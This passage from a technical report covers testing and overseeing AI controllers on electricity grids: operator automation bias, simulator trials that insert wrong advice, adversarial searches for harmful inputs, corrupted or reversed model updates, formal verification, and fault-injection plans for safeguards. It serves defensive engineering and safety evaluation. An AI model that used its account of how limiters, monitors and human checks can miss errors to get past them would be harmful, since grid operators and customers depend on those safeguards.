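The Dutch transmission operator TenneT has a tool called GridOptions that proposes several plans to relieve overloaded lines. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it one of the first AI decision-support tools in a control room. Operators keep full control over which plan to use. They rated the tool highly in a user study, but their satisfaction does not show whether they would notice a bad plan.

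Koster (2025) observed work in TenneT's control room and described in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* why checking can be difficult there. Operators collect information from many separate systems. When forecasts differ from actual conditions, they have to search those systems under time pressure and may settle for a less favourable solution. Adding an AI screen could lengthen the "understand" step instead of shortening it.

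Koster also notes, as does *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, that GridOptions gives advice in one direction only. Both favour tools that operators can question and correct. Questioning a tool could help an operator find the weakness in a plan, but it takes time, so it suits planning for tomorrow's congestion better than correcting an overload within minutes.

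The largest current programme is AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity, railway and air-traffic control whose partners include TenneT and the French transmission operator RTE. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a CORDIS summary on the European Commission's research portal, reports that the project had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios by September 2025. It also had protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust, and software that simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures. The summary gives no results from operators. The project's February 2026 slides (AI4REALNET, 2026) list an alarm function in its assistant for grid operators. Such an alarm would be valuable if it warned that the AI could not handle a situation early enough for a person to take over.

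PNNL is also continuing its work. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) presents a programme of training and human-factors studies in the same replica control room.

Other industries have shown that larger trials are practical. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment in a simulated chemical-plant control room with 92 participants in four groups of 23. One group worked under standard conditions, and another had the most support, including AI advice. Comparing groups with different levels of support helps separate the AI's effect from that of better alarms or procedures. However, the participants' average age was 25, and only some knew control-room work. In aviation, 21 commercial pilots tested a digital assistant in a cockpit simulator within about a month in autumn 2025, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. A group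 of transmission companies could recruit a similar number of operators.

None of these grid studies reports how often operators accept wrong AI advice, which is the figure a safety calculation needs.

### Is a human in the loop a real safeguard?

CISA and its partners argue that human involvement improves safety because operators understand the context and can catch errors. Taking part in decisions also keeps operators in practice for emergencies. The agencies hold people ultimately responsible for functional safety and recommend adding points where a person must intervene when an AI updates control logic. NERC likewise presents AI as supporting system operators rather than replacing them in its 2024 white paper on AI in real-time system operations.

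Some evidence suggests that experts have knowledge a model lacks. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) describes a machine-learning algorithm trained on data from the eastern North American grid. Experts' scores of their own confidence in the algorithm predicted behaviour that its built-in confidence scores missed. The article doesn't say how many experts took part or how much time they had, so the finding supports expert review before deployment more than it supports approval during an emergency.

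Researchers who build language-model agents for the grid also often limit them to giving advice. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) cites GAIA, a dispatch assistant that leaves final decisions to human dispatchers. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) lists human oversight as a requirement for agents that run network studies, partly because of the European Union's AI Act. It outlines a plan for evaluating such agents but does not yet show that the oversight catches their mistakes.

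In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are often unable to do the checking such policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt faulty systems. If the same happened in a control room, managers might approve an unsafe AI because an operator signs off each command, and then blame the operator when something went wrong.

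Requiring approval can also make the grid less safe by delaying corrections. On the example feeder, an approval step would delay every useful correction to stop a rare harmful one, which the limiter can block without delay.

CISA and its partners accept part of this criticism when they warn about problems that escalate before operators notice. The disagreement is over how much an untested human check should count as a safeguard. Studies of automation bias give good reason not to count it at all until the company has measured how its own operators respond to wrong advice.

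### Designing the operator's role

An operator who is supposed to catch the AI's errors needs a display that does not depend on the AI. On the example feeder, this means a voltage reading from a separate meter, sent over a separate path, with its own alarm. For slower decisions, the screen can show the measurements first and reveal the AI's advice only after the operator has recorded a preliminary choice. This takes longer but prevents the advice from shaping the operator's first impression.

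An AI's reasons for a recommendation help when the operator can check them. For example, if the AI says "Start generator B because the voltage at substation C would fall to 0.88 pu", the operator can check that voltage with a conventional power-flow calculation. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* mentions DrAgent, which sets out its fault analysis step by step for operators to inspect. A fluent explanation can still be wrong, and CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for OT.

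Showing alternative plans makes it easier for an operator to reject one, because there are others to consider. The alternatives should include doing nothing, with its predicted result. However, plans from the same model can share an error. If the model has the wrong position for one switch, all of its plans may be unsafe.

The off switch has to stop the AI and start the fallback, because leaving the example feeder's inverters at zero reactive power is unsafe on a sunny afternoon. The switch should also work when the controller has frozen or its network link has failed, and the confirmation on the screen should come from the inverters rather than the AI. The company should test these cases regularly and record how long each transfer to the fallback takes.

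Operators also need written authority to refuse advice or switch the AI off without asking a manager. Usage targets can undermine that authority. Swissgrid had reasons to increase the low use of its tool while the tool was still advisory, but an operator whose acceptance rate appears in a performance review may hesitate to reject a doubtful recommendation.

Manual practice should cover diagnosis as well as switching. Operators can regularly solve simulated problems with the AI unavailable, with one false measurement, or after the AI hands over control halfway through an event. If their times or error rates worsen between sessions, they need more practice or a smaller role in the safety case.

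### Inserting wrong advice in a simulator

The company can test whether operators catch errors by giving them advice it knows is wrong. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) describes a suitable method, although its subject is augmented-reality displays. Each participant received eight suggestions in random order. Five were the best choice, two were poorer and one was the worst available. The researchers told participants that suggestions could be incorrect, but not how accurate the AI was or whether each decision had been right.

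A power company could run a trial that gives operators deliberately wrong AI recommendations, based on hazards the company has already identified. Some recommendations should be obviously wrong, such as raising a voltage that is already high. Others should be plausible but rest on a false reading that the operator can detect only from an independent display. The trial should also include emergencies that the AI fails to mention, and a comparison group of operators who work without AI.

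The company needs to record how often operators accept wrong advice and how often they reject good advice, because an average score can hide a weak safeguard. Suppose that operators working alone choose a bad action 8 per cent of the time. With an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, they accept 60 per cent of its wrong advice and replace 2 per cent of its correct advice with something worse. Their overall error rate is then

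0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.049

or about 5 per cent. The AI has improved their decisions, yet as a safeguard against its errors the operators have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.6.

For a trial to support a PFD of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, operators would have to catch 29 out of 29 independent errors. If they missed one, the trial would need at least 46 errors, and if they missed two, at least 61. Repeated tests of one person are not independent, so the company should spread the errors over many operators and shifts. It should also check each person's results, because one operator who accepts everything could go unnoticed in an average of 0.1.

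Operators become more watchful if errors are too frequent. If one recommendation in eight is seriously wrong, a trial needs 232 decisions to include 29 errors. At 15 minutes each, that takes 58 hours, or about five hours for each of 12 operators. An error rate of one in 100 would be closer to normal work but would take 60 hours per operator. A practical compromise is to run the shorter trial and then insert occasional errors into routine training over the following year. The shorter trial's result is probably optimistic, because operators in a simulator know they are being tested.

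### When a PFD of 0.1 is justified

The earlier risk calculation gave the operator of the example feeder a PFD of 0.1 for disconnecting the solar plants after the limiter and relay have both failed. The time budget above showed that a person cannot keep the voltage below 1.05 pu, but the calculation concerns damage to customers' equipment, which may take longer. Suppose that equipment can tolerate the resulting voltage for 10 minutes and the operator needs two minutes to respond to an alarm. The figure of 0.1 is then reasonable if:

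- the alarm uses a meter that neither the AI, the limiter nor the relay depends on
- such alarms are rare enough that operators take each one seriously
- the response is a single written action that operators practise and may take without permission
- the command to disconnect the plants travels over a path that still works when the AI and limiter have failed
- a simulator trial supports the figure, including at night and during busy periods.

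If equipment could be damaged within a minute, the operator's PFD would be 1, however good the training.

The time an override takes also depends on the number of feeders. Once the alarms have made the problem clear, an operator who needs 45 seconds for each disconnection could complete about 13 in 10 minutes. Disconnecting 1,000 feeders after a faulty update would take more than 12 hours, unless the company had built and tested a single command that disconnects them all.

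If the trial gave a probability of failure on demand of 0.3 instead, the calculated frequency of damage would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 33,000 a year. The limiter and relay just meet the target without the operator. The company should make sure they continue to do so and treat the operator as extra margin. The calculation should include no risk reduction from an operator who only approves the AI's recommendations using the AI's own data.

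## Testing the AI model before installation

The risk calculation for the example feeder assumed one harmful command a year, but nobody had measured that rate. Tests before installation can reveal the conditions in which the controller makes dangerous errors and estimate an upper limit on how often it makes them. Engineers usually test the controller on past data first, then on simulated events missing from those data, and finally on deliberately corrupted inputs. All figures for the example feeder in this section are illustrative.

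### Replaying past data

In a replay test, engineers give the AI recorded data that they kept out of its training. This is simple for a demand forecast, because the forecast does not change the demand. Testing a controller is harder because its settings affect the voltage. If the example feeder's controller would have absorbed 1 Mvar more at noon than the old equipment did, the voltage 10 seconds later would have differed from the recorded one. The company therefore has to run the recorded demand and solar output through a model of the line and recalculate the voltage after each setting.

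Randomly chosen test readings would have near-copies in the training data, as in Hoque and colleagues' study. Testing on a complete later year is stricter because that year's data includes changes to the line since training. A company that plans to use one model on many feeders should hold out whole feeders too. It should also reserve some data for a single final test, because engineers who adjust the controller after every disappointing result gradually fit it to the test data.

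Another mistake is to test the model with information it would not have in service. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, reports an experiment in which language models forecast wind turbine output. Over 48 hours, the average error of Gemini 3 Flash fell from 366 to 190 kilowatts after the researchers grouped past readings into 16 levels and added wind speeds for the coming two days. Those speeds came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that uses observations from the time. In service, the model would have only a weather forecast, which would contain errors, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

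Even a well-designed replay contains only events that happened during the recording period. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) note in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that some high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career. Five years of data are even less likely to include them.

### Simulating rare outages and changed layouts

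Engineers can simulate the missing events. For the example feeder, they might supply the line from the more distant substation, take a solar plant out of service or hold the transformer on one step, and repeat each case at noon, sunset and midnight. The simulation should include the moment of the change, because the controller's next setting will still rely on readings from the old layout.

Larger networks have too many combinations of outages to simulate them all. A network with 46 lines and transformers has 1,035 possible double outages and 15,180 triple ones. A network with 1,000 has 499,500 double outages. Simulating those at one second each would take almost six days for a single level of demand.

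The way engineers select test cases therefore affects how many of the worst ones they find. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing 80 of the 1,035 double outages on a standard 39-node network. Choosing lines that were already heavily loaded found 52 per cent of the 20 worst cases on average, while a random choice found 8 per cent and choosing lines between the best-connected nodes found none.

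If engineers test the controller in the same simulator they used to train it, it may perform well only because it has learned the simulator's mistakes. They should repeat the tests with different assumptions, such as a reactance of 6.2 ohms instead of 3.1, and preferably with a second simulator from another team.

### Corrupting the inputs

To test the AI with corrupted inputs, engineers can imitate ordinary faults by dropping readings, freezing a meter, delaying messages or subtracting 0.06 pu from the far-end voltage reading. They can then calculate the true voltage that results from the AI's settings. They can also supply consistent false readings from two of the feeder's three meters. The comparison between meters would miss these, so this test measures how much harm the other safeguards would have to prevent.

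An adversarial test uses an algorithm to search for the most harmful small change to the model's inputs. On the example feeder, the algorithm could alter each voltage reading by up to 0.002 pu, the typical meter error, and look for the combination of changes that pushes the controller's setting furthest in the wrong direction. Random errors of the same size would rarely produce that combination.

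Harmful inputs can be very rare. Damare and colleagues' attacks on their microgrid controller succeeded from at most 8 in 100,000 starting states, so a search from 1,000 states would probably have found no successful attack. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no harmful input exists, and a better algorithm might still find one.

### Errors that an average hides

Suppose the company tests the example feeder's controller on 1,000 replayed and simulated days.

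| Condition | Days | Average voltage error | Highest voltage | Days outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 940 | 0.006 pu | 1.044 pu | 0 |
| Fast-moving clouds | 40 | 0.011 pu | 1.049 pu | 0 |
| Supply from another substation | 15 | 0.014 pu | 1.062 pu | 6 |
| Far-end meter failed | 5 | 0.019 pu | 1.071 pu | 4 |

The average error over all 1,000 days is 0.0064 pu, barely higher than on an ordinary day, and the controller stays within the limits on 99 per cent of days. However, it fails on 6 of the 15 days when another substation supplies the feeder and on 4 of the 5 days when a meter has failed. Five days are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that the feeder should switch to its fallback when that meter fails.

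The company should therefore report the number of tests, the number of failures and the worst voltage for each condition. It should also record how long each violation lasts, since equipment may tolerate 1.06 pu for a few seconds but not for hours. These measures can change which version of a model the company should choose. For example, retraining might lower the average error to 0.0058 pu but raise the highest voltage to 1.085 pu, which would make the new version more dangerous despite its lower average error.

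Zheng and colleagues similarly warn that, for vehicles and robots, good benchmark results for one model do not show that the complete system stays within its limits or fails safely in unfamiliar conditions. For the feeder, this means testing the controller by itself to see how often it would rely on the safeguards, and then testing it with the limiter and fallback.

### Grid2Op and the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

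Grid2Op is open-source software for training and testing AI controllers on simulated transmission networks. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) describes how, at each step, the controller observes voltages, line flows and demand, changes the network and receives the new state. Most changes are to the network's layout, such as switching lines or reconnecting equipment within a substation so that power flows along a different path.

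The French transmission operator RTE developed Grid2Op and has used it since 2020 for its Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. Entrants' controllers run a network in five-minute steps, typically for days or weeks of simulated time. If a line stays overloaded for too long, the simulator disconnects it, and the extra load on other lines can lead to a blackout. In the 2020 competition, the score combined the cost of energy lost in the lines, the cost of changing generators' output and a much larger cost for a blackout. One track included an opponent that disconnected lines without warning. A 2021 competition also rewarded controllers for alerting an operator before they failed.

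These competitions test long sequences of decisions, in which an early mistake can cause trouble hours later. A replay that checks one output at a time would miss these delayed effects. But the final score averages many scenarios, so a controller can score well despite blackouts. A controller that scores 95 in 98 weeks and −50 in two weeks with blackouts averages 92.1. One that scores 90 in all 100 weeks has a lower average, but a power company would probably prefer it.

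The simulator calculates the settled state of the network at each step, so it does not model frequency swings or the fractions of a second in which protection acts. The score does not penalise voltages outside their limits, and controllers normally receive correct measurements. A high score is therefore evidence that a controller can manage overloads, but little evidence of how well it would control voltage on the example feeder.

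### Language-model agents on grid tasks

Recent evaluations usually give a language model access to conventional grid software and check its answers by recalculating them. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* compares models with and without such software, using 40 random variations of each of four standard networks. When Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 worked from text alone, their voltage estimates for a 57-node network were off by 0.087 to 0.100 pu on average, almost as much as the example feeder's entire permitted range. With a power-flow program, their errors were below 0.0001 pu. *GridMind* (2025) also reports consistent solution quality across language models when conventional software does the calculation.

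Deciding what to do with correct numbers is harder. The tutorial tests an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 39 cases, most of them involving overloads, bad voltages or a power flow with no solution. The agent could adjust generators, switch lines or disconnect customers, then rerun the power flow and make further changes. It removed every violation in 17 cases. Its success fell from 8 of 13 cases on a 14-node network to 6 of 13 on a 30-node network and 3 of 13 on a 57-node network. A version that had to propose one repair without running any calculation succeeded in 3 of the 39 cases.

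GPT-4o is too old for these rates to apply to current models. The decline in these rates on larger networks is still a good reason to test an agent on a network as large as the one it will work on. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a similar system and presents it as an exploration rather than a product ready for use.

Mylonas and colleagues gave newer models the double-outage problem described above. Each agent could check 80 of the 1,035 cases and report 20, and the researchers repeated the test at eight combinations of demand and generation.

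| Method | Share of the 20 worst cases reported | Severity of the worst case checked, compared with the true worst |
|---|---|---|
| Lines already heavily loaded | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 96% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% | 90% |
| Command-R | 2% | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | 83% |

The best language model did worse than a simple ranking that needs no AI. GPT-5.5's results also varied widely, averaging 30 per cent with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Command-R checked 13 per cent of the worst cases but seldom submitted a report. None of the language models tried to correct the problems they found, although they had a tool for it. The test used a simplified power-flow calculation that ignores voltages, so its results cannot be used to rank the models for voltage control.

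Mylonas and colleagues define two measures that a company could use in its own tests. Severity regret is the gap between the worst case that exists and the worst case the agent checked. The false-safe rate is the share of dangerous cases missing from the agent's report or included without a supporting calculation. The researchers counted 52 cases as dangerous, so an agent allowed to report only 20 would have a false-safe rate of at least 62 per cent. To get a useful figure, the company has to let the agent report every dangerous case it finds.

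On smaller problems, the strongest agents make few errors. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers 41 kinds of engineering task, including short-circuit calculations, relay settings and battery schedules. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software met all the physical constraints in 40 of 41 public cases and in all 41 newly generated ones. Four cheaper or smaller models averaged 0.66 to 0.93 out of 1 in one software environment and 0.44 to 0.85 in another. One failure was a fault current a thousand times too small. The company should therefore test the exact combination of model and software it plans to install.

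Trashchenkov also found an error in his own scoring program. Three agents independently and correctly located a fault in the same section of a line, but the program marked them all wrong. The reference solution had not revealed the mistake because it used the same code as the scoring program. A company that writes its own tests could have the same problem, so an engineer should work out some answers by hand.

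Harder tasks leave more room for error. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 questions that required finding and combining evidence from linked power-system data, with limits on time and tool use. The best model reached 74.2 per cent joint accuracy.

A single run is also a poor test of a system whose answers vary. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* recommends counting a scenario as a success only if the agent succeeds in every repeated trial. An agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time would pass all 10 independent trials only about 60 per cent of the time. The tutorial also proposes measuring a safe-failure rate, which is how often the agent withholds its numbers and explains the problem when a check fails. This rate would be especially useful in a control room, because an operator can fall back on conventional software but might not notice an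 invented result.

### Proving the worst output of a neural network

Formal verification mathematically checks a model's behavior for every input in a stated range, instead of testing only a sample. Andreas Venzke and Spyros Chatzivasileiadis of the Technical University of Denmark introduced it to power systems in 2019, for neural networks that classify grid states as safe or unsafe.

The method works well for networks of simple units called ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a value z, and outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise. If z can range from L (below zero) to U (above zero), four conditions describe the output h exactly:

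h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ U × b

h ≤ z − L × (1 − b)

The variable b can only be 0 or 1. The conditions force h to be 0 when b is 0 and to equal z when b is 1. Writing these conditions for every unit turns the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can then find the input that produces the worst output.

Consider a tiny controller with two units. Its input x is the far-end voltage above 1.00 pu, in hundredths of a pu, and can range from 0 to 6. The units output h₁ = max(0, x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x − 4), and the controller absorbs

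0.5 × h₁ − 1.5 × h₂ Mvar

Up to 1.04 pu, the controller correctly absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises, reaching 1.5 Mvar. Above 1.04 pu, the second unit switches on and the output falls. At 1.06 pu, the output is 0.5 × 5 − 1.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the controller supplies 0.5 Mvar and raises a voltage that is already high. A test set with no voltages above 1.04 pu would not reveal this error, but a solver finds it by checking which units can be on together.

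Two units have at most four on-off combinations, but 225 units have up to 2²²⁵. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking each one, but the calculation still quickly becomes too slow as networks grow. Newer tools such as αβ-CROWN first enclose each unit's output between straight lines, which gives a quick but cautious limit on the network's worst output. They then split the problem into smaller parts and tighten the limit in each.

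*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applied αβ-CROWN to neural networks that choose generator settings for grids of 57 to 793 nodes. The neural networks had three layers of 75 to 250 units. Giraud and colleagues trained one version normally and another with a penalty for its worst possible violation. The table gives the largest violation of the generators' active-power limits for the neural networks that set generator output directly. One pu of power is usually 100 megawatts for these test grids.

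| Grid | Largest violation in 5,000 tests | Proven upper limit, normal training | Proven upper limit, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 nodes | 0.00 pu | 2.37 pu | 1.31 pu |
| 118 nodes | 0.00 pu | 6.06 pu | 1.14 pu |
| 300 nodes | 0.00 pu | 29.73 pu | 16.50 pu |
| 793 nodes | 0.00 pu | 38.86 pu | 4.11 pu |

The 5,000 tests found no violations by these networks, but the proofs do not rule out violations of hundreds of megawatts or more. The true worst cases may be much smaller, because the researchers stopped each calculation after 100 or 300 seconds, when the limits were still loose. Engineers cannot tell from such a result whether a violation can occur unless the tool also finds an input that causes one, which they can then examine.

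The best result came from a second design, which predicts the voltage at every node. Giraud and colleagues proved that, after worst-case training, its predictions never overload a line in the 57-node grid for any demand in the range they studied. On the 793-node grid, its predictions could still exceed a voltage limit by up to 0.35 pu, far too much for practical use. The predictions also did not balance supply and demand exactly at each node, so the proofs apply to a state slightly different from the one the real grid would be in.

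Such a proof applies only to the inputs and layout that engineers specified. Giraud and colleagues varied demand between 60 and 100 per cent of its normal maximum and kept each layout fixed. Narrowing the range reduced nearly all the proven violations of the first design to nearly zero. A company could therefore verify the AI for a narrow range and switch to the fallback outside it. It would still need a separate check, such as the barrier certificates described earlier, of how the line responds to a sequence of settings.

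### How many failure-free tests are enough?

The earlier rule of dividing three by the length of a failure-free record comes from a short calculation. If a controller fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

| Failure rate to support | Failure-free trials needed | Time at one independent day per trial |
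|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 months |
| 1 in 365 | 1,095 | 3 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years |

The second row matches the risk calculation's assumption of one harmful command a year. One failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 from 30,000 to about 47,000. If engineers retrain the controller to correct that failure, they start the count again with new test cases.

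Testing on many feeders at once saves less time than it seems to. A thousand feeders produce 30,000 feeder-days in a month, but one heatwave or software fault can affect them all, so the feeder-days are far from independent. The test would also cover only one month's weather.

Simulation makes it practical to test this many days. If a simulated day takes one minute, 100 processors can complete 30,000 days in five hours. The company can also concentrate on dangerous conditions. If storms occur on 1 per cent of days and the controller passes 300 simulated storm days without a failure, its failure rate on such days is at most 1 in 100, so storms account for at most one failure in 10,000 days overall. A random sample would need about 30,000 days to include that many storms. The company still has to test ordinary days separately, and the result depends on knowing how common storms are. If they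 occurred on 3 per cent of days, they could account for up to three failures in 10,000 days.

Running more simulations cannot correct a mistake in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out the transformer's delay, all 30,000 simulated days leave it out, and the formula still gives 1 in 10,000. That figure applies to the real feeder only as far as the simulated one behaves like it. Engineers can test this by comparing the simulator's predictions with measurements from days when the layout changed or equipment failed. They have no such measurements for events that have never happened on the feeder, so the company should repeat the risk calculation with a much higher rate of harmful commands than the tests support.

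## Testing the safeguards on real equipment and in trial operation

The tests in the previous section measure the AI's mistakes, but the example feeder's safety depends mainly on the limiter, relay and fallback that stop those mistakes. Normal operation rarely tests them. If the controller sends one harmful command a year, as the risk calculation assumes, the limiter would take 300 years to receive 300. Engineers therefore replace the AI with a program that sends bad commands on purpose. Damare and colleagues used a similar approach to test their microgrid safeguard, attacking the neural network it guarded in a simulation. All figures for the example feeder in this section are illustrative.

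### A hardware-in-the-loop bench

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real control equipment to a real-time simulation of the grid. The simulator must finish calculating each time step within that step's duration, because the equipment runs in real time. The test bench for the example feeder includes a real limiter, overvoltage relay and one inverter, all the same models that the company will install. The line, the transformer and the other devices are simulated.

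1. The simulator calculates the voltage at the feeder's three meters and sends the readings through a network emulator, which can delay, drop or alter messages.
2. The AI, or a test program in its place, sends four settings to the limiter.
3. The limiter passes, trims or rejects each setting.
4. The real inverter applies its setting, and the simulator uses the inverter's measured output in its next calculation.
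5. An amplifier reproduces the far-end voltage at the relay's terminals. If the relay trips, the simulator disconnects the solar plants.

One recorder with a single clock logs every event, so engineers can measure how long each device took.

A company may not need to build its own bench. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), now called NLR, reports 14 completed projects on its test bed for distribution control software and work with 12 power companies. At the laboratory, Wang, Simpson and colleagues (2021) connected control software to real solar inverters and a simulated Hawaiian Electric feeder with more than 2,000 nodes. An earlier test there (NREL, 2019) had the same voltage target as the example feeder and included runs with conventional control for comparison, but it covered only four hours of a moderately sunny day. Neither test involved a learned controller.

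### A learned controller on real hardware

*Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* (2022) describes a German Aerospace Center test of an AI controller that had to keep the voltage within 0.005 pu of nominal on a low-voltage network with ten connection points. A real-time computer simulated the network in steps of 100 microseconds. One 30 kVA amplifier reproduced the network's voltage, and a second served as the converter, whose reactive power the AI could change every second. The researchers trained one copy of the controller in simulation and another on the hardware, for 10,000 seconds each.

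| | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive power needed to hold the voltage at 1 pu | −3 to 4.6 kvar | −4.5 to 6.5 kvar |
| Delay before the voltage followed a change in active power | 5 steps | 7 steps |
| Voltage with 3 kW of generation and no control | about 1.004 pu | above 1.006 pu |
| Test of the trained controller | Stayed within the band | Left the band at times, mainly at low active power |

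A limiter based on the simulation would have used the wrong delay and the wrong voltages. However, the researchers suspect that capacitors in the amplifier caused the extra demand for reactive power, so part of the difference may come from the bench rather than the grid. A company should measure its bench's errors before it adjusts the AI or the limiter to fit the results. *OptiQU* (2026) describes a voltage-control project in which engineers check the laboratory set-up against field conditions, then test every algorithm on it before installation.

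Results from simulation alone can look much better. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained controllers on network models whose impedances were wrong by up to 20 per cent, and the controllers still corrected the voltage on the accurate model. The team included engineers from the grid operator ISO New England, but it used no hardware and called practical deployment "nascent".

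Moving a controller to a real-time simulator does not by itself expose errors in the models used to train it. *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) matched the generator and inverter models on its test platform to those used in training. This is a sensible way to check timing and connections, but it cannot reveal a mistake that both sets of models share.

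In bench tests, engineers also have to judge safeguards by a different standard from controllers. *Distributed model predictive control via finite-step control Lyapunov functions* (2026) describes a small direct-current network whose conventional controllers ran on one type of computer, while separate microcontrollers checked message times and safety limits. The controllers performed worse than in simulation, with the voltage settling further from its target, but the prototype met its safety requirement because the voltage stayed in the safe range.

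### Adding network delay

Krishnan, Aftab and colleagues (2025) write in *Real-Time Co-Simulation for DC Microgrid Energy Management with Communication Delays* that most tests of energy management software assume ideal communications or a simplified network. They built a test bench that connects a grid simulator, a real controller and a network emulator.

A small increase in communication delay can make control unstable. *Experimental Characterisation of Distributed Reactive Power Sharing under Communication-Induced Stress* (Gomez Anccas, MacPherson and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on two real 15 kW inverters under conventional control, connected over a network that lost 3 per cent of messages. The inverters shared reactive power correctly with delays of up to 90 milliseconds, but the stability limit lay between 90 and 100. Tuning the control to respond more strongly lowered this limit.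 A single test at 50 milliseconds would have shown no problem, so engineers should keep increasing the delay until control fails. The example feeder's controller acts every 10 seconds and should tolerate much longer delays, but engineers can find its limit only by testing.

Delay is also hard to detect from electrical measurements. In the simulations for *High-Fidelity Digital Twin Dataset Generation for Inverter-Based Microgrids Under Multi-Scenario Disturbances* (2026), delay changed the frequency only slightly and caused no sharp disturbance. The limiter's check on the age of each message therefore needs its own test.

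### A fault-injection plan for the example feeder

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose and recording how the system responds. Engineers should write the pass criteria before the tests so that nobody can relax them after a disappointing result.

| Injected fault | Expected response | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands, from slightly too high to 600 Mvar | Limiter trims or rejects them, and five blocks in 10 minutes start the fallback | No accepted setting takes any point on the line outside 0.95 to 1.05 pu |
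| Far-end meter freezes | Monitor rejects the reading within five minutes and starts the fallback | True voltage stays within the limits throughout |
| Far-end meter reads 0.01 to 0.06 pu low | Comparison with the other meters starts the fallback | True voltage stays within the limits throughout |
| Settings arrive 5 to 60 seconds late or not at all | Limiter rejects settings more than 10 seconds old, and inverters switch to their own curve | No late setting takes effect, and each inverter switches within 31 seconds of its last valid setting |
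| Network link fails in one or both directions | Controller stops when its readings are 20 seconds old, and inverters switch by themselves | All inverters switch within 51 seconds and ignore the AI after reconnection until it passes the return checks |
| Corrupted model update: an altered file, or a correctly signed model with reversed outputs | Installer rejects the altered file, and test readings with known answers expose the reversed model | Neither model controls an inverter, and the previous version is running again within an hour |
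| Fallback fails and leaves the inverters at zero reactive power | Relay disconnects the solar plants and an alarm alerts the operator | Relay opens its contacts within 6 seconds of the voltage passing 1.06 pu |

The 51 seconds in the link test come from two timers that run one after the other. If only the path for readings fails, the controller keeps sending settings for 20 seconds, and the inverters then hold the last setting for another 30 seconds. Testing each timer separately would not show that the inverters can follow outdated information for 50 seconds.

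The size of a fault matters as much as its type. A far-end reading that is 0.06 pu low starts the fallback. If the reading is only 0.028 pu low, the fallback does not start, because the middle meter differs from the average of the other two by 0.014 pu and the threshold is 0.015 pu. If the controller then held the reported voltage at 1.03 pu, the true voltage would be 1.058 pu, and the feeder would fail the test.

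Lowering the threshold to 0.010 pu would solve this problem, but the meters' random errors would then cause a false alarm every two or three days. Averaging three successive readings would remove nearly all of these false alarms if the errors are independent, but it would delay detection of a real fault by up to 20 seconds.

Fault sizes from other studies may not suit the feeder. *An AI-Enabled Hybrid Cyber-Physical Framework for Adaptive Control in Smart Grids* (2025) simulated delays of 20 to 120 milliseconds, 5 per cent message loss and false voltages of up to 0.03 pu. On the example feeder, those delays would be harmless and the false voltages would not exceed the monitor's threshold. The company should instead choose faults just below, just above and far beyond each of its own thresholds.

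Some tests should disrupt the AI and its safeguards together, to look for shared causes of failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, includes power, memory and scheduling among these causes, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds corrupted data. Engineers can switch off a shared power supply, overload a shared processor and falsify every reading that the limiter and the controller share. They should also create conditions where no permitted setting keeps the voltage within its limits, to see what the limiter does when its calculation has no solution.

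The fallback needs to be tested in the same way. *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* (2026) presents a method for checking conventional droop control while an attacker falsifies both measurements and commands. Testing the fallback on the example feeder means sending the false readings again after the inverters have switched to their fallback curve, and repeating the tests with the line supplied from the other substation.

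### Measuring missed, needless and late interventions

Three measures describe how well a safeguard performs:

missed interventions = harmful cases not stopped in time / all harmful cases

needless interventions = interventions in harmless cases / days of normal operation

time margin = time to harm − time to intervene

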